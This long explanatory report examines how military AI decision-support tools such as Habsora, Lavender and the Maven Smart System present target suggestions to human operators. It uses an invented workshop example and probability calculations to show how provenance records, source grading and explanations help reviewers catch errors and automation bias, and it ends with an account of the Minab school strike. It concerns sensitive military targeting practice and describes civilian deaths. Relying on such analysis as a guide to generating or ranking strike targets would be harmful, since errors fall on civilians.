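# Explanation interfaces for military AI operators: questioning target suggestions and detecting bias

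## How a target suggestion reaches a human operator, and who has to question it

Armed forces have used computers to sort information for commanders for decades. A decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses information and makes suggestions to a person who decides. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review from the University of Southern Denmark, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) distinguish software that organises and presents past data, software that predicts, and software that recommends a course of action, though many products mix these functions. Older systems followed fixed rules and always gave the same output for the same input, for instance when calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer ones learn statistical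 patterns from large collections of data, and people often struggle to follow how they get from input to output. The review also cautions that calling the software "support" presumes that it helps.

Such software can produce target suggestions, which point an analyst to an object or person as a possible military target before any human has confirmed it. An operator then has to accept, question or reject the suggestion. "Operator" here means anyone with that job, whether analyst, approving intelligence officer, legal adviser or commander. The explanation interface is the part of the screen and workflow that shows operators why the software made a suggestion and lets them examine it.

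### From raw data to a decision to strike

The example in this section is an invented two-storey building at the edge of a town, with a vehicle workshop downstairs and a flat upstairs. The order of the steps below comes mainly from a public statement by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) about their own procedure. Other armies divide the work differently, and in practice the steps overlap.

The process begins with intelligence collection. A drone films lorries at the workshop at night, an interception unit records a call in which a man mentions "the garage", and an informant reports that a militia repairs pick-ups there. Four years earlier, an analyst entered the address in a database as a militia depot. The people who handle these items each see only one of them, and decide what it shows, how far to trust it and how to label it. The software then uses those labels. The IDF says its tools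 work on sources that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised, so the material reflects human judgement and error before any algorithm runs. An outdated record can be the only error. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports a preliminary US assessment that intelligence maps had not shown that a school in Minab, Iran, which a US missile hit in February 2026, had been converted to civilian use.

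Fusion joins the items that seem to concern the same place. For the workshop, the software ties the film, the call, the informant's report and the old database entry to one set of coordinates, and it can do this without anyone watching. The user sees one symbol on a map with four records behind it. Someone still ought to decide whether the man on the phone meant this workshop or another one. That usually falls to the analyst, who can only question the link if the screen shows that it was a guess.

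A detection model may then mark objects in an image, such as a lorry or a rocket launcher in the yard. A scoring model may also compare the workshop's record with those of places that analysts have already confirmed as military, and score the resemblance. The US National Security Agency's Skynet programme, which Nadibaidze and colleagues describe, reportedly scored people in this way, using the call and travel patterns of mobile phone users in Pakistan to find couriers for terrorist groups. The human decisions at this step were made earlier, when people chose the training examples and the score above which a building appears on an analyst's list. Either choice can become unsuitable in a new place without anyone noticing. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If trained on Houston,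 it would not necessarily perform well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

The workshop then appears on the analyst's screen as an outlined roof or a line in a queue. She is the first person to see it as a possible target, and she first decides only whether it is worth examining. If it is, the IDF's rules require her to examine the basis and validity of the suggestion independently, using its sources and any other relevant information. She has to decide whether the workshop is a military objective, which means that its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. The treaty definition also requires that destroying it offer a definite military advantage. Much of the information she needs may be missing from the software's data. For example, the militia may have moved out last year, and the lorries may belong to a bakery.

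An authorised intelligence officer then approves or refuses her identification. He will probably see her file but not the raw feeds, and he must decide whether the evidence in it justifies her conclusion. Suppose she has written that the workshop has a high score and that drone film supports the score. Unless the file lists the data used to calculate the score, he cannot tell whether the film is separate evidence or was already counted in the score.

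Lawyers and the staff who estimate civilian harm review the target next. They see the file, the proposed weapon and hour, and whatever the intelligence staff know about the people nearby. They must advise whether the target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and which precautions are feasible. The IDF states that its procedures require this assessment for each strike rather than by category. At this stage the reviewers must also consider the flat above the workshop, and they cannot learn who sleeps there from an explanation of why a model scored the workshop as military.

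The commander sees the shortest version, which gives a location, a purpose, an estimate of harm, legal advice and the available weapons, and decides whether to strike, when and with what. In a May 2026 CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas notes that the commander or the commander's advisers have to know where intelligence comes from, whether or not AI has curated it. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel in the office of the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it.

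On paper, at least four people question the workshop before anyone attacks it. How closely they question it depends a good deal on how many other buildings are waiting. Klare cites White House figures for the US total in Iran of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. The IDF counted 15,000 in the first 35 days of its 2023 offensive in Gaza, or about 430 a day. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command before the Iran war, has said that his staff built a system able to attack over a thousand targets a day. At those rates, each reviewer has a strong incentive to assume that the previous one checked properly.

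### Habsora, Lavender and the Maven Smart System

Habsora, "the Gospel" in English, is an IDF tool that deals with objects, mostly buildings. Intelligence analysts first used it in an operation in 2021. According to the IDF, the software combines large amounts of data from separate datasets and suggests that the analyst look at particular objects that are more likely to have a military affiliation. The analyst is then supposed to weigh each suggestion against its sources. But intelligence personnel told the Israeli magazine +972 that the work was more like a production line, where officers were judged by the number of targets they produced and had no time to look into each one.

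Lavender concerns people, and the two public accounts of it differ. The IDF calls it a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups in Gaza, and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack. The +972 reporting, which Nadibaidze and colleagues summarise, describes a machine-learning system that uses surveillance data about Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants to rate each person from 1 to 100 on the likelihood of active membership in the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The magazine's sources also said that, after a sample check reportedly found the list 90 per cent accurate, officers treated it much like an order and spent about 20 seconds on each name. Outsiders cannot settle which account is right. The difference matters for explanation because users of a database need to see its records, and users of a score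 also need to know what produced it.

The Maven Smart System is the US counterpart and by far the broadest of the three. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video using computer vision. Palantir Technologies makes the present system, and in 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency managed the programme. The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, infrared data, location tags and electronic communications into a single map of the battlefield. As of 2024, yellow boxes on the map reportedly marked potential targets and blue boxes marked no-strike zones. Operators can move a detection into a workflow for commanders to consider, and the software also proposes which unit should strike, with which munition and from which direction. Klare adds that from late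 2024 the system included Anthropic's language model, Claude, which users could use to generate and rank target lists. By May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic over its refusal to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had recruited other AI companies, including OpenAI.

### Two questions an explanation can answer

An analyst looking at the outlined workshop can ask "what is this based on?" or "why did the model give it this score?". These questions are easy to confuse, and an interface can answer one without answering the other.

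When an operator asks what the suggestion to target a building is based on, the answer is a set of records, such as film from three nights, one phone call, one informant and one old database entry. She can check each of them against what is actually there or what actually happened. Why the model gave the building its score is a separate question, about the software. Perhaps night traffic and the distance to a known depot raised the score, while the phone call hardly counted. That explanation could describe the model accurately and still tell her nothing new about the building. It also happens that the sources are sound but the model has given them absurd weights.

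Designers can show her four kinds of material. The most direct is the sources themselves, with their provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from, when it was collected and what has been done to it since. This record would show her that the database entry is four years old.

A confidence score is a number shown beside the suggestion, such as 87 per cent. Its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of cases that prove correct. If only 60 of every 100 buildings marked 87 per cent are military, the score misleads the operator, however precise it looks.

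Explanations of the model address why it gave a target its score. Feature attribution divides the score among the inputs, such as night traffic and location. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the model to give another result, for example that the workshop would have stayed below the threshold without the lorries. Written reasons put the case in sentences, now often written by a language model. Both model explanations and written reasons should be judged by their faithfulness, the degree to which they describe what actually produced the output. A paragraph about the workshop can be fluent, plausible and even true of the building without having anything to do with the score.

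### System bias and automation bias

"Bias" has two senses here, and they call for different remedies. System bias means that errors fall systematically more often on some groups, places or kinds of object than on others. For example, if most of the confirmed depots in the training data were garages in poor districts, the model may flag every busy garage in such a district. Automation bias is the human tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. It leads to overreliance, which means accepting a wrong suggestion. The opposite error is underreliance, which means rejecting a correct one. A commander will count that as a failure too if it means missing a real rocket store.

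The two biases are worse together, because a skewed model does the most damage when people have stopped checking it. But they have to be detected differently. An analyst who examines the workshop carefully and finds the bakery has overcome automation bias and caught one false alarm, but she cannot tell from that case whether the model tends to misjudge garages. To find such a pattern, someone has to compare many suggestions and their outcomes, and a screen built to explain one suggestion at a time does not provide that comparison.

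### Where the demand for explanations comes from

In 2016, before the present systems arrived, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, called for prototypes of "explainable AI". Intelligence analysts were among the intended users. According to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself*, DARPA wrote in the call that an analyst who gets recommendations from an algorithm "needs to understand why the algorithm has recommended certain activity". The prototypes were meant to let users get answers to questions such as "when do you fail" and "when can I trust you". DARPA also wanted psychologists to assess whether users trust a system more when it explains itself. For targeting, increased trust is an awkward measure of success, because explanations should not make operators trust wrong suggestions.

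Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in international armed conflicts, obliges both those who plan an attack and those who decide on it to do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but the IDF lists feasible precautions among its own obligations, and US commanders have to minimise civilian casualties as far as feasible. The article does not require an explanation interface, but it makes a strike hard to defend if the strike rests on a score whose basis nobody could examine.

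The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". It also repeats the department's 2020 AI principles. The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The "equitable" principle commits the department to taking deliberate steps against unintended bias.

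These texts require less than they seem to. Traceability in this sense applies to a system as a whole, so a department could satisfy it with good documentation even if the analyst sees only an outlined roof. The directive's specific requirements for the human-machine interface cover which actions fall to the operator and which to the system, the system's status, and how to switch functions on and off, but not the evidence for a particular target. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which on a plain reading leaves out software that only makes suggestions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues for changing this so that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets would count as a weapon system in its own right.

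It is less certain than it was a year ago which of the American texts still apply. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest update, and in May Lyngaas reported that it was still in effect. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to issue a new version. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still treated the update as pending on 24 July. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has since issued it, so the 2023 wording is the latest that anyone can safely quote, and the 2020 principles stand at least as part of that wording.

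The joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for choosing targets, ranks below the directive. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and keeps commanders responsible whatever tool they use. It also anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. This would reverse the workshop's path, since a strike that someone must start today would go ahead unless the operator stopped it.

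The June memorandum also rescinded National Security Memorandum-25, the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, along with its associated guidance. It ordered a replacement policy within the same 90 days. The White House wants military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum's public text does not include the words "traceable" or "explainable", and the only bias it mentions is ideological.

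## Traceable intelligence: showing the sources behind a suggestion

To question the suggestion about the workshop, the analyst has to trace the symbol on her map back to the four records behind it and find out what people and software did to each one along the way. She can only do that if everyone who handled the records before her logged what they did as they worked. With hundreds of targets waiting, nobody will reconstruct those steps afterwards.

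### Building the record

A useful provenance record starts from single claims rather than whole documents. "Lorries come to the workshop at night" is one claim and "a militia repairs pick-ups there" is another, and either can be true without the other. Each claim needs a link to the item it came from, along with who collected that item and when, a grade for its reliability, and every processing step since. For the invented workshop the record might look like this:

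| Claim | Source item | Collector | Date | Grade | Processing since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorries come at night | Film from three nights | Drone unit | Last week | A2 | A detection model marked the lorries |
| A man speaks of "the garage" | One phone call | Interception unit | Nine days ago | F3 | Software translated the call and matched "the garage" to this address |
| A militia repairs pick-ups here | Informant's statement | Informant's handler | Two weeks ago | C3 | An analyst summarised it |
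| The building is a militia depot | Database entry | A former analyst | Four years ago | C2 | Staff moved it twice to newer databases |

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published a general scheme for such records called PROV. It describes any history with three kinds of element. An entity is a thing whose history someone may want to trace, such as a film clip, a transcript or the finished target suggestion. An activity, such as filming, translating or scoring, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software responsible for an activity or an entity.

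In the phone call example, the interception unit is an agent, recording the call is an activity, and the audio file is an entity. Translation software then uses the audio file to produce a text. PROV records that the translation used the audio file, that the text derives from it, and that the software acted for the unit. Another activity matches "the garage" to an address, and another calculates the score. Someone can follow the links back from the suggestion to the items that derive from nothing else in the system. PROV also has a separate link type for quotation, which helps when one report repeats another.

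It has no standard field for how far to trust a source, so an army has to add one. NATO forces use a version of the Admiralty code, which goes back to British naval intelligence in the Second World War and gives every report a letter and a number. The letter grades the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source that nobody can judge. The number grades the information as 1 (confirmed by other sources), 2 (probably true), 3 (possibly true), 4 (doubtful) or 5 (improbable), with 6 for information that nobody can judge. The two marks are separate because a report can be false even when its source is usually reliable, or true when its source usually isn't.

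The F3 on the phone call therefore means that nobody knows who the speaker is, but what he says is possible. The code works better for human sources than for cameras. The drone is rated A because its camera works and its coordinates are right, and the film does show lorries. But identifying them as militia lorries is a separate judgement, and a careful record would list it on its own line with the name of whoever made it.

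The last column of the table is the easiest to neglect. Stop Killer Robots' *Use of automated targeting system in Gaza* quotes the IDF on Habsora's "rapid and automatic extraction of updated intelligence". Extraction, like any other processing step, can introduce errors. Suppose a report reads "the militia used the garage until the spring" and the software extracts "the militia used the garage". The analyst can catch this only if the record links to the original sentence. Citations in language model summaries need to do the same.

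### Whether the records concern the same building

All four records in the table are assumed to be about the same place. Armies have tried to make links between records more reliable with ontologies. An ontology is an agreed vocabulary for the kinds of things in the data and the possible relations between them, precise enough for software to use. *A Knowledge Model for Explainable Military AI*, an article from the consultancy Semantic Arts, describes one for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Forrest Hare, a retired US Air Force targeting officer, is building it on the Basic Formal Ontology, an international standard that its maintainers deliberately limit to about 30 very general classes.

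Hare complains that the units that collect and produce intelligence each organise it in their own way. Existing records work for things that stay put, such as facilities, but not for a lorry that appears only occasionally and whose owner has good reason to hide it. He asks how anyone knows that the lorry in today's image is the one from yesterday. His model emphasises space and time, and it gives "site" a strict geographical definition so that the term is used consistently by people and in software. In the workshop example, the record could then keep the site constant while the building's use changed from militia depot to bakery garage.

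A vocabulary can give the analyst somewhere to record that a person or a program decided it was the same lorry, and on what grounds, but it can't settle whether that decision was right. The decision is another claim with its own provenance. Hare argues that a commander must be able to learn why an intelligence team reached its conclusions. An ontology plausibly helps with that, but Semantic Arts reports no test of whether analysts who use the model catch more wrong links than analysts who don't.

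### What the analyst can ask

The analyst can first use such a record to check how old the information is. The four-year-old depot entry shows why one date is not enough. Staff may have moved it to a new database last year, and if the screen shows the date of that move as "last updated", the old claim looks recent. She needs to know when someone last observed militia activity at the workshop. PROV can store that date if the system records the observation as an activity with its own start and end. Showing the right date does not oblige anyone to act on it, as the school strike in Minab would demonstrate.

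She can also ask who reported a claim, and the record should let her trace it back past the last person who handled it. "Source: target database" is true of the depot entry but doesn't show where the claim came from before it was entered. Tracing it further, she may find a former analyst's name, then a report the analyst relied on, and then perhaps the same informant who spoke to his handler two weeks ago, which would mean that two of her four records come from one man.

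Evidence against the suggestion is harder to find. PROV records where claims come from but has no standard link for one claim contradicting another. Designers can add such a link, but someone then has to enter the contrary evidence, and people building a case for a target have little reason to look for, say, a business licence showing that the building is a bakery. An empty "contrary evidence" box could mean that a thorough search found nothing or that nobody searched. The analyst needs to know which, so the record should list the searches as well as the results.

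### When two reports share an origin

Arithmetic can show how much a hidden common source matters. If we leave out the film and the phone call, the analyst might have two reports that a militia repairs pick-ups at the workshop, one from the informant and one from an allied service. Before either arrived, she would have given a garage of this kind a 10 per cent chance of being military, or odds of 1 to 9. If each report is five times as likely to turn up when the workshop is military as when it is civilian, each independent report multiplies those odds by 5.

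The informant's report moves the odds from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of 5/14, or about 36 per cent. If the allied service has its own informant, who knows nothing of the first, its report moves the odds again to 25:9, a probability of 25/34, or about 74 per cent. But if the allied service copied the first report, its report adds no evidence and the probability stays at about 36 per cent. Without provenance the two files look the same, so the operator cannot tell whether the workshop is probably military or probably civilian.

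Often the operator will not know whether the allied service copies the first source or works independently. If she thinks the two equally likely, the probability that the workshop is military is about 43 per cent, assuming that an independent report turns up half the time for a military workshop and a tenth of the time for a civilian one, and that a copier always repeats the first report. Averaging the answers for copying and independence would give about 55 per cent, which is too high because it ignores that matching reports make copying more likely. The second report therefore loses most of its value when she does not know where it came from.

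An unnoticed copy can also raise the grade of the report it was copied from, because under the Admiralty code a claim gets a 1 when other sources confirm it. The error grows as more copies are counted as separate evidence. Treating four reports from one informant as four independent witnesses would raise the probability from 10 to almost 99 per cent.

Software designed to combine large numbers of reports may suggest a location because it appears in them repeatedly. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott, a war crimes researcher, gives a hypothetical example involving Habsora. The army holds machine-readable reports about one militant, drawn from satellite images, phone data and covert sources. The same location recurs in them, so the software suggests it. Elliott thinks it "wholly probable" that in Gaza this would be the man's family home. Checking for copied reports would miss the fault, because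 all the reports could be correct and come from separate origins. They establish that the militant is often there, but not that the building serves a military purpose. A record should therefore attach each source to the particular claim it supports, and not just to a location.

### What the Israeli military says about Habsora

Most public information about the sources Habsora shows its users comes from the IDF. In its statement on the software, first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF says the analyst conducts an independent examination "in light of the sources the suggestion is based on" and of additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". The material may include satellite imagery, intercepted communications, human sources, captured documents and open sources. The IDF adds that its tools do not generate intelligence that an analyst could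 not otherwise reach.

If so, every suggestion can be traced to items an analyst can in principle open. But the statement sets out the analyst's duty without describing her screen, so it is unclear whether she gets the original recording or a colleague's summary, and whether dates and reliability grades are included. The duty is based on a standing procedure that binds all IDF intelligence officers. The statement describes this procedure without reproducing its text.

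In December 2023 the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) filed a freedom-of-information request asking the army to disclose whatever it could about Habsora, and asked the chief military prosecutor to examine the system urgently. According to ACRI's English summary of the exchange, *Examining the use of "The Gospel" System*, the army replied on 18 February 2024 that the system gives the "investigator" the information on which it relies, in a way that lets him easily collect and understand it. The army said that, for each recommendation, a person then independently examines the intelligence material and recommends whether to approve the target, and at least one other party separately reviews that decision. The letter is in Hebrew and the English wording is ACRI's, so the word "easily" should not be given much weight. The army's description of how Habsora displays its sources is still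 the closest thing to a public description of the system's explanation interface.

ACRI's lawyer, Gil Gan-Mor, also warned that users receive the conclusions of such systems as a black box, with nobody able to monitor how the system works or justify what it recommends. In a statement that The Jerusalem Post quoted, the association added that these systems work best with plentiful, high-quality data and long supervised training, while battlefield intelligence is new and keeps changing. It also asked whether biases in the system could lead the army to attack the wrong targets. Showing the sources partly meets the first objection, because the analyst can see the material and judge it. But it does not explain how Habsora weighed the film against the phone call, and it cannot show whether the system is biased, because no single file can reveal that.

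The reply also fits poorly with what the IDF had said a few months earlier. *Israel's Targeting AI*, by Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, reports that in 2023 the IDF gave as its goal a "complete match" between Habsora's recommendation and the human analyst's. Read charitably, this means that no strike goes ahead unless the analyst, working separately, has reached the same conclusion as the machine. That would be a sensible safeguard but a bad measure of performance. Suppose that Habsora makes 100 suggestions and 20 are wrong. An analyst who approves everything without opening any sources achieves a complete match, while one who catches all 20 errors agrees with the machine only 80 per cent of the time.

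Sylvia points out that the IDF did not explain what happens when the two disagree. That is the most important thing to find out when judging whether a display of sources works, since disagreements are where the sources have changed somebody's mind. He also mentions that Habsora reportedly produces no output giving reasons for its selections. This need not contradict the reply to ACRI, because software can list its sources without stating a reason.

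Defenders of the IDF say that such disagreements occur. Elliott cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who describe the tools as a very preliminary part of the process, after which the recommendations go to more senior intelligence officers and legal advisers. Mimran says that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject them and send them back. *Beyond The Headlines* (2024), a post on Articles of War, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, puts much of the criticism down to misunderstandings of how armies function and what AI tools can realistically do. That may well be fair to some of the critics. But Mimran's "sometimes" could mean one recommendation in three or one in a thousand, and only the army has the figures.

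No outside body appears to have checked any of this. The military advocate general's office told ACRI on 29 February 2024 that use of the system was "fully consistent with the legal obligations that apply to the IDF". In April, ACRI and the Akevot Institute asked the attorney general to set up an independent external team to investigate. ACRI's account of the correspondence ends with that request.

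Reports suggest problems with the underlying data, though they do not establish what an analyst sees. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Washington Post, reported that senior IDF officers had debated the quality of the intelligence. If the data are faulty, an analyst who follows an accurate provenance record will reach a faulty item. She may recognise the fault, but only if the item itself gives her some reason to doubt it.

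### What a list of sources leaves out

Even by the IDF's own description, the analyst begins with sources that the software has selected. These sources led it to suggest the building, so they will tend to support the suggestion. Suppose that a second informant reported last month that the militia had moved out, but someone filed his report under the name of the workshop's owner and nothing links it to the address. The analyst will never see that report, even if the provenance of the other records is perfect. If it is as strong as the earlier reports, it would divide the odds by 5, bringing the 74 per cent down to 36, and the 36 per cent back to her starting estimate of 10.

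Sylvia argues that Israel's dense surveillance of Gaza gave it near-comprehensive knowledge of conditions around each target. If he is right, the army may well already have the evidence about the bakery, and the problem is getting it to the analyst. She would need a way to search everything the army holds on the address, the owner and the vehicles, including items the software ignored. Collecting more intelligence would not solve this problem. The IDF's statement allows for additional information but seemingly leaves the analyst to decide when it is relevant, which she can hardly do for a report she doesn't know exists.

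Classification restricts which sources she may open. Handlers protect the names of informants, and allied services often share a conclusion on condition that its origin stays hidden. Her screen may then show only a grade and a summary, so she can check how old a report is but not whether it has the same origin as another. In the calculation above, the informant's report and the allied report might sit in separate compartments, with nobody cleared to read both. Software with access to both trails could compare them and warn her that the reports share an origin without naming it. Security officers might refuse to allow this because the warning would reveal a little about the source. Without such a warning, she cannot tell whether the figure should be 36 or 74 per cent.

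The IDF's statement and its reply to ACRI both call the human examination "independent", which seems to mean that a person reaches her own view instead of adopting the machine's. That is useful, but if the analyst rereads the four records that Habsora used, her conclusion rests on the same evidence as the suggestion, and so does that of the officer who reads her file after her. Suppose that each reviewer misses, on average, one wrong suggestion in five. If their misses are unrelated, the pair will let through one in 25. If both miss for the same reason, such as a depot entry that looks current, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first did not, and the rate stays at one in five. To check the evidence itself, someone has to look at something new, such as film taken in daylight when the bakery is loading.

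That takes time. Elliott calculates from IDF announcements that the air force struck about 36 targets an hour over the first 100 hours of the 2023 campaign. He estimates that perhaps ten lawyers were available for targeting decisions at any one moment, a number he considers generous, which would have given each about 17 minutes per target. His figures are rough, and he accepts that analysts had probably validated some of these targets before the war. That would have saved time on the day, but some of the evidence would have been old. Cox, a former US military lawyer, objected in a reply to the article that legal review of every target is good practice when feasible but not required, and that Elliott had put far too much faith in anonymous sources.

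Elliott suspects that both sides are describing the same tools accurately. He suggests that the IDF describes their intended use, collating intelligence for an analyst to examine, while the anonymous officers recall how colleagues used them once the war began, when a recommendation had in effect become a validation. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a follow-up written nearly nine months into the war, likewise concludes that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. Analysts could have seen the same list of sources on screen in both the IDF's account and the officers'.

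Provenance records could help decide between them. PROV can represent a review as an activity with an agent, a start and an end, and links to the items it used. Logs in this form would show which sources each analyst opened before approving a target and for how long, and whether the analyst looked at anything Habsora had not supplied. An external team of the kind ACRI asked for could check a sample of these logs against the IDF's account without publishing any sources. It is not publicly known whether the IDF keeps such logs.

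## The Minab school strike: when warnings about old intelligence did not stop an attack

The US missile strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is the closest thing on public record to a test of traceable intelligence. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. A US analyst had noted in 2019 that the site had changed, and commanders had reportedly received alerts that their intelligence on Iranian targets was out of date, but the attack went ahead. Most of the public account comes from unnamed officials, so some details may be wrong.

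Sources differ on the death toll. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab gave a final figure of 156 in early April, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, while Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168. The figure 168 is therefore used both for the number of children killed and for the total death toll.

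### From naval base to school

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), on land that was once inside the installation's perimeter. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall appeared between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016, Military Times reports. Bloomberg reports that the walls were finished and the entrances separate by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had its own website and social media accounts and could be found in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

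The Pentagon's central database of foreign military sites, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees it, and analysts still enter much of the information by hand. Its planned successor, the more automated Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. These details come from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. In the mid-2010s, data on targets in Syria were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. By 2020, the US Government Accountability Office had already pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

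The main targeting database still listed the Minab site as an IRGC facility. The Maven Smart System also uses such records. Defense One (2026) explains that Maven generates targets by cross-referencing open sources with classified ones, such as the DIA's databases. It suggests that the open sources probably become more valuable once a conflict has begun, but the school was hit on the first day.

### A note in an unconnected tool

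The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder also reports that staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

A provenance record would not have solved this on its own. An operator who traced the classification back to its origin would presumably have found an analyst's description of a building that still lay inside a military compound, and would have had no reason to doubt it. The contrary evidence was in another program, much like the misfiled report that the militia had left the workshop. A search by coordinates across both programs might have found it without any new intelligence.

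The New York Times reported in June that the satellite pictures behind the target were seven years old and showed no school, according to NDTV. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account, because pictures that old would date from about 2019, after the walls and the play markings had appeared. The stated age may be approximate, or the pictures may have shown the yard too coarsely for anyone to recognise a playground. Displaying the date of the pictures would not have told an operator which explanation was correct.

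### Many reviewers with the same assumption

US planners use the term "deliberate target" for a fixed site that they select in advance. Albergotti, whose sources include former military officials, thinks the compound was probably on a target list that the US has compiled over decades and Central Command maintains. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers look over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they normally send the target for a further check, in which computer vision software compares satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone requested that check for Minab.

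The order of these steps is a weakness. The comparison could have revealed the new walls, but someone had to become suspicious first, and reviewers with only outdated information had little reason to.

The New Indian Express, relaying Bloomberg's September investigation, reports that intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders were among those who reviewed the target. Confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout, which is unsurprising if they all started from the same entry. Diplomatic negotiations had collapsed shortly before the operation, and staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets.

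A civilian-harm mitigation team might have started from different evidence, since its job includes mapping the civilians around a target. But Central Command had cut its team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

US doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip the check on the first day of a campaign. It remains unclear whether anyone carried it out before the Minab strike.

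### The alerts that commanders set aside

In July, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that information about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. They then approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of his sources said that the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets, and that this contributed directly to the mistake.

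The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that there were several alerts and that they were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’* quotes the messages as saying that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". CNN's sources mention senior commanders, but it is not publicly known whether the lawyers and imagery specialists saw the same messages.

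As far as the reports show, these alerts warned that the intelligence was old, not that the site had changed. Most barracks are probably still barracks after seven years, so a commander who ignores such an alert will usually be right about any one target. But if 300 targets have old records and each has a 1 per cent chance of now being civilian, the chance that all 300 are still military is about 5 per cent.

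The 2019 note was stronger evidence because it described a change at this particular site. A commander in a hurry can fairly easily dismiss a warning that a record is old, but the warning is harder to dismiss if it includes an analyst's later report of new construction. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone saw the note and the warning about the record's age together.

### What part Maven played

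It has not been established that AI selected the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether it had, and the Pentagon has not publicly answered. The site's long-standing classification suggests that it could have reached the target list without software. Maven helped integrate information and set priorities for the campaign, and Klare cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets, but none of this shows what Maven did with the Minab record.

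Early accounts mostly blamed people. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Just Security summarised the preliminary finding as outdated DIA target coding. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who build target lists for missing public information about the school or failing to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than the current human-led process. That is plausible for software with access to current images and the open web, but he does not test it.

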